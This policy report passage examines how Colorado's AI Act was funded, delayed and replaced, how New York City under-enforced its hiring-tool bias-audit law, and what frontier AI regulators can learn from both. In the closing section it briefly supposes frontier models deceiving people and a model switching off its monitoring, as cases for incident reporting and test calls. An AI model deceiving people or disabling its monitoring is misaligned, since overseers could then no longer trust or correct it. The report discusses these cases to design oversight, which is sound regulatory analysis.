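- notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that the program had discriminated

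An impact assessment had to describe the program's purpose, data, performance measures and monitoring, and analyse whether the program posed a risk of discrimination. The hospital could write the assessment itself. The state would not normally have seen it, but the attorney general could demand it, and the hospital would then have had 90 days to hand it over. None of the three frontier laws expressly gives officials a similar right to a developer's internal records.

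Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and he could write detailed rules but did not have to. A company had a defence if it found and fixed a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and also followed a recognised risk framework, such as NIST's combined with the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. The company had to prove all of this, which would have saved the state some work. But the attorney general would still have needed someone who could tell whether a company's risk programme worked in practice or consisted only of unused policies.

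### The money Colorado set aside

In its *Final Fiscal Note* (2024), the nonpartisan Colorado Legislative Council Staff estimated that the state needed no new money to enforce the act. The staff expected the attorney general's Department of Law to absorb a "minimal" increase in work, and assumed that companies would obey the law and that few cases would reach court. The note listed district attorneys as enforcers, although the act gave that power to the attorney general alone.

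The state's courts expected far more work because they thought the act might cover their own software. They asked for $673,957 and 7.6 posts in the first year, mostly for probation services. That was more staff than the state planned to hire to enforce the act. The analysts disagreed about the software, and legislators later funded half a post.

An unfunded office could have checked only a small share of companies' impact assessments. If 2,000 companies each wrote one assessment a year, and an official took a day to read each one, reading a tenth of them would take 200 days, roughly a full year's work for one person, before any investigation.

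The 2026 replacement law brought slightly more money. A first estimate from the Colorado General Assembly (2026) gave the Department of Law $100,403 and 0.8 of a post. Two days later, after committees amended the bill, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) cut this to $46,190 and 0.4 of a post, for one year only. That pays for about five months of a lawyer's time to consult the public and write rules, but not for anyone with technical skills. By comparison, California's Department of Justice had expected to need about $2 million a year for SB 53, which covers only a handful of companies.

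### Why the act never took effect

Forman, Glasser and Shah (2024), in *Colorado’s Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*, report that Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that lawmakers could not agree on changes in their regular 2025 session. That August, they postponed the law's start to June 30, 2026.

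In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the act, claiming among other things that it was unconstitutionally vague and burdened trade between states (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). The Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. On April 27 a judge suspended enforcement at both sides' request (HR Dive, 2026). Polis signed the replacement on May 14.

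Compliance costs, vague duties, federal pressure and the state's lack of capacity could all have contributed to the rewrite. The order of events suggests that worries about the burden on companies came first. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the rewrite to growing concern about overregulation, and lists the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws as one sign of that concern. Companies also disagreed about who should be liable when a tool discriminates. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) describes Polis's proposal to hold the developer liable if the deployer had used the tool as designed, and the deployer liable otherwise.

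Federal pressure probably affected what the rewrite said more than whether it happened. Legislators had already delayed the act once when President Trump issued his December 2025 order on state AI laws, and Polis released his proposal a month before the court order. But the final bill left out the diversity provision that the Justice Department had challenged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). Even so, Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal was still singling out the repealed act in July.

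A shortage of state staff is not among the public explanations for the repeal, but it probably made the other problems worse. The hospital could have learned from the attorney general's rules what an adequate impact assessment looked like, but the state had not finished any rules almost two years after Polis signed the act. The attorney general may have been sensibly waiting for legislators to decide what the law would require. Legislators had also given him no money to write rules, which made it easier for opponents to call the duties vague.

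### A law that is easier to check

The replacement, SB 26-189, drops the impact assessments, the risk management programmes and the specific duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A deployer must still tell people when automated technology will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the technology's role and how to request a human review. Developers must still document their products' uses and limitations.

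EPIC, a privacy group that supported the original act, objects that the new law removes important safety and testing requirements. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both versions, backs the new law, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes broad support from both parties. The new law is easier to enforce because an investigator can find out whether a rejected nurse received a notice within 30 days without knowing any statistics. But the notice does not show whether the program treats nurses fairly. Colorado's general anti-discrimination law still applies, so somebody may have to answer that question in court.

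Until 2030, the new law also gives most companies 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can seek penalties. It drops the exemption that let small deployers skip impact assessments and some other duties (Alston & Bird, 2026).

As of November 20, 2026, the law was due to take effect on January 1, 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The attorney general must adopt rules by the same day. He published a draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26, where business and consumer groups disagreed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

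The attorney general has said he will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". He may not be able to pursue even those in January, because the April court order bars enforcement until he has finished the rules and the court has ruled on xAI's case. The order also covers any law that amends the original act. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was still suspended in October.

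### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the city's law on automated hiring tools in July 2023, after delaying enforcement twice. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer that uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

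The audit's central measure is the "impact ratio," which is the lower group's selection rate divided by the higher group's. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city's law does not set a minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might be breaking another.

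The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit, and each employer decides for itself whether it needs one.

Enforcement starts mainly with complaints, which people can make online or through the city's 311 line. But a rejected applicant usually cannot tell that a tool was involved, let alone that the employer should have had it audited. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* (2026), a software vendor's article, says the city received two complaints in two years.

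### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's first two years of enforcement. Timko and Schmidt describe it in detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for a firm that sells bias audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, called 311 with test complaints and re-examined 32 companies that the department had already reviewed.

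Three-quarters of the test calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Operators often sent callers to other agencies, and told one caller to complain to the employer being reported. The system did not record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools. The city's low number of complaints was therefore very weak evidence that employers were complying.

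The department had found one problem among the 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and how employers had published the results. An investigation might not confirm all of them, but a few differences of opinion would not explain so large a gap.

The department had a workbook for investigating such cases and could have consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but it had not used the workbook for these reviews or asked the office for help. The Comptroller's staff found the potential violations by reading published audits more carefully, without needing to run any hiring software.

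The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources had forced it to rely on complaints. That reliance also made it less likely to find such evidence. The department fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and more use of the technology office. It resisted recommendations to look harder for violations by studying why complaints were so rare, searching for cases itself and fully investigating the 17 potential violations.

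### How many employers complied

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tried to measure compliance from outside by having 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found bias audits for 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants for 13 (about 3%). The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law. If the students found no audit, the employer might not use a hiring tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the law's definition, or might have hidden the audit somewhere on its website. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that the absence of a document does not show whether anybody has broken a rule.

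New York City kept no central collection of the audits. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every one they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, covering only about 2% of the Fortune 500. Some employers had erased earlier results by posting new audits at the same web address.

The audits were also less informative than they looked, because in 83% of them the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. In the example above, suppose the tool had also assessed 50 people of unknown sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, it would have advanced 40 of 150 women, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If it advanced all 50 instead, the ratio would rise to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this kind of calculation for the published audits and found that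 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the applicants of unknown race or sex are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that these applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

Some auditors used artificial data, which the rules allow when there is too little real data. In at least one audit, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores, so the results probably did not reflect how the tool treated people. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) traces such problems to the city's rules, which left auditors to decide how to get access to a tool and what evidence to collect.

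Gerchick and colleagues did not know of any enforcement action under the law when they wrote. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, so an employer that used an unaudited tool for a year could in principle owe more than $500,000. That is a serious fine for most businesses, but it will not deter an employer with good reason to think the city will never check.

### Which lessons apply to frontier models

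Hiring laws and frontier laws give officials very different problems.

| | Laws on automated decisions | Frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Potentially thousands that use the software | A handful of large developers |
| What decides whether a company is covered | Often how it describes its own use of a tool | Computing power and revenue |
| What officials can measure | Differences between groups in real decisions | Test results with no agreed threshold |
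| How often harm can occur | Whenever an employer fills a job | Rarely, but on a very large scale |

Frontier regulators should find it much easier than New York City did to identify the companies they regulate. New York State's DIGIT can list the large frontier developers on one page and call any that has not registered, whereas the city could not identify the employers its law required to get an audit. Frontier laws also apply directly to the companies that build the models, while the city's law applies to employers, who mostly rent their tools from software companies and may not have the data an auditor needs.

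Null compliance could still occur with incident reports, because SB 53 leaves developers to judge whether a model's deception is serious enough to report. If Cal OES receives no reports in a year, there may have been no serious incidents, or developers may have missed them or interpreted the definition narrowly. To tell which, officials would need to see some of the cases that developers decided not to report. A short log of those cases that officials could inspect would be enough to start with.

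The effects of hiring tools are easier to measure than the risks of frontier AI. A tool that screens 10,000 applicants a year produces 10,000 results, from which anyone with the data can calculate an impact ratio. A state cannot estimate the rate of AI-assisted biological attacks this way, so it has to rely on model evaluations, which need far more expertise to interpret. It is therefore discouraging that New York City officials missed problems in documents whose most important number, the impact ratio, comes from a single division.

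However, a state could easily avoid many of the city's failures. It could keep its own dated copies of every frontier AI framework, so that a developer could not replace one unnoticed. Officials could review each framework against a written checklist, and a second person could repeat a sample of the reviews. The city had experts available but did not use them, so the state's law could require officials to consult a technical unit before closing a case.

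States could also copy the Comptroller's test calls. With the agreement of Cal OES's director, California's State Auditor could submit a fictitious report of a model switching off its monitoring, then track whether the report reached someone who understood it and how long that took. This would take a few days' work and would not require access to a model.

Colorado's political problems may be less relevant to frontier AI laws, which mainly affect a few large developers and so give fewer businesses a reason to fight them. Colorado's act affected hospitals, banks, landlords and employers across the state, and Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* shows technology, banking and other business groups still pressing for changes to the rules for its replacement. The lesson about money does apply to frontier laws. Legislators should fund rulemaking and technical staff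 when they pass a law, because a regulator without rules or technical staff will struggle to answer companies that call their duties unclear.

A state should also arrange an early outside review of its own office. New York City had been enforcing its law for 29 months when the Comptroller published his findings. If developers replaced their models every ten weeks, a frontier AI regulator could misjudge about a dozen generations in that time without anyone noticing.
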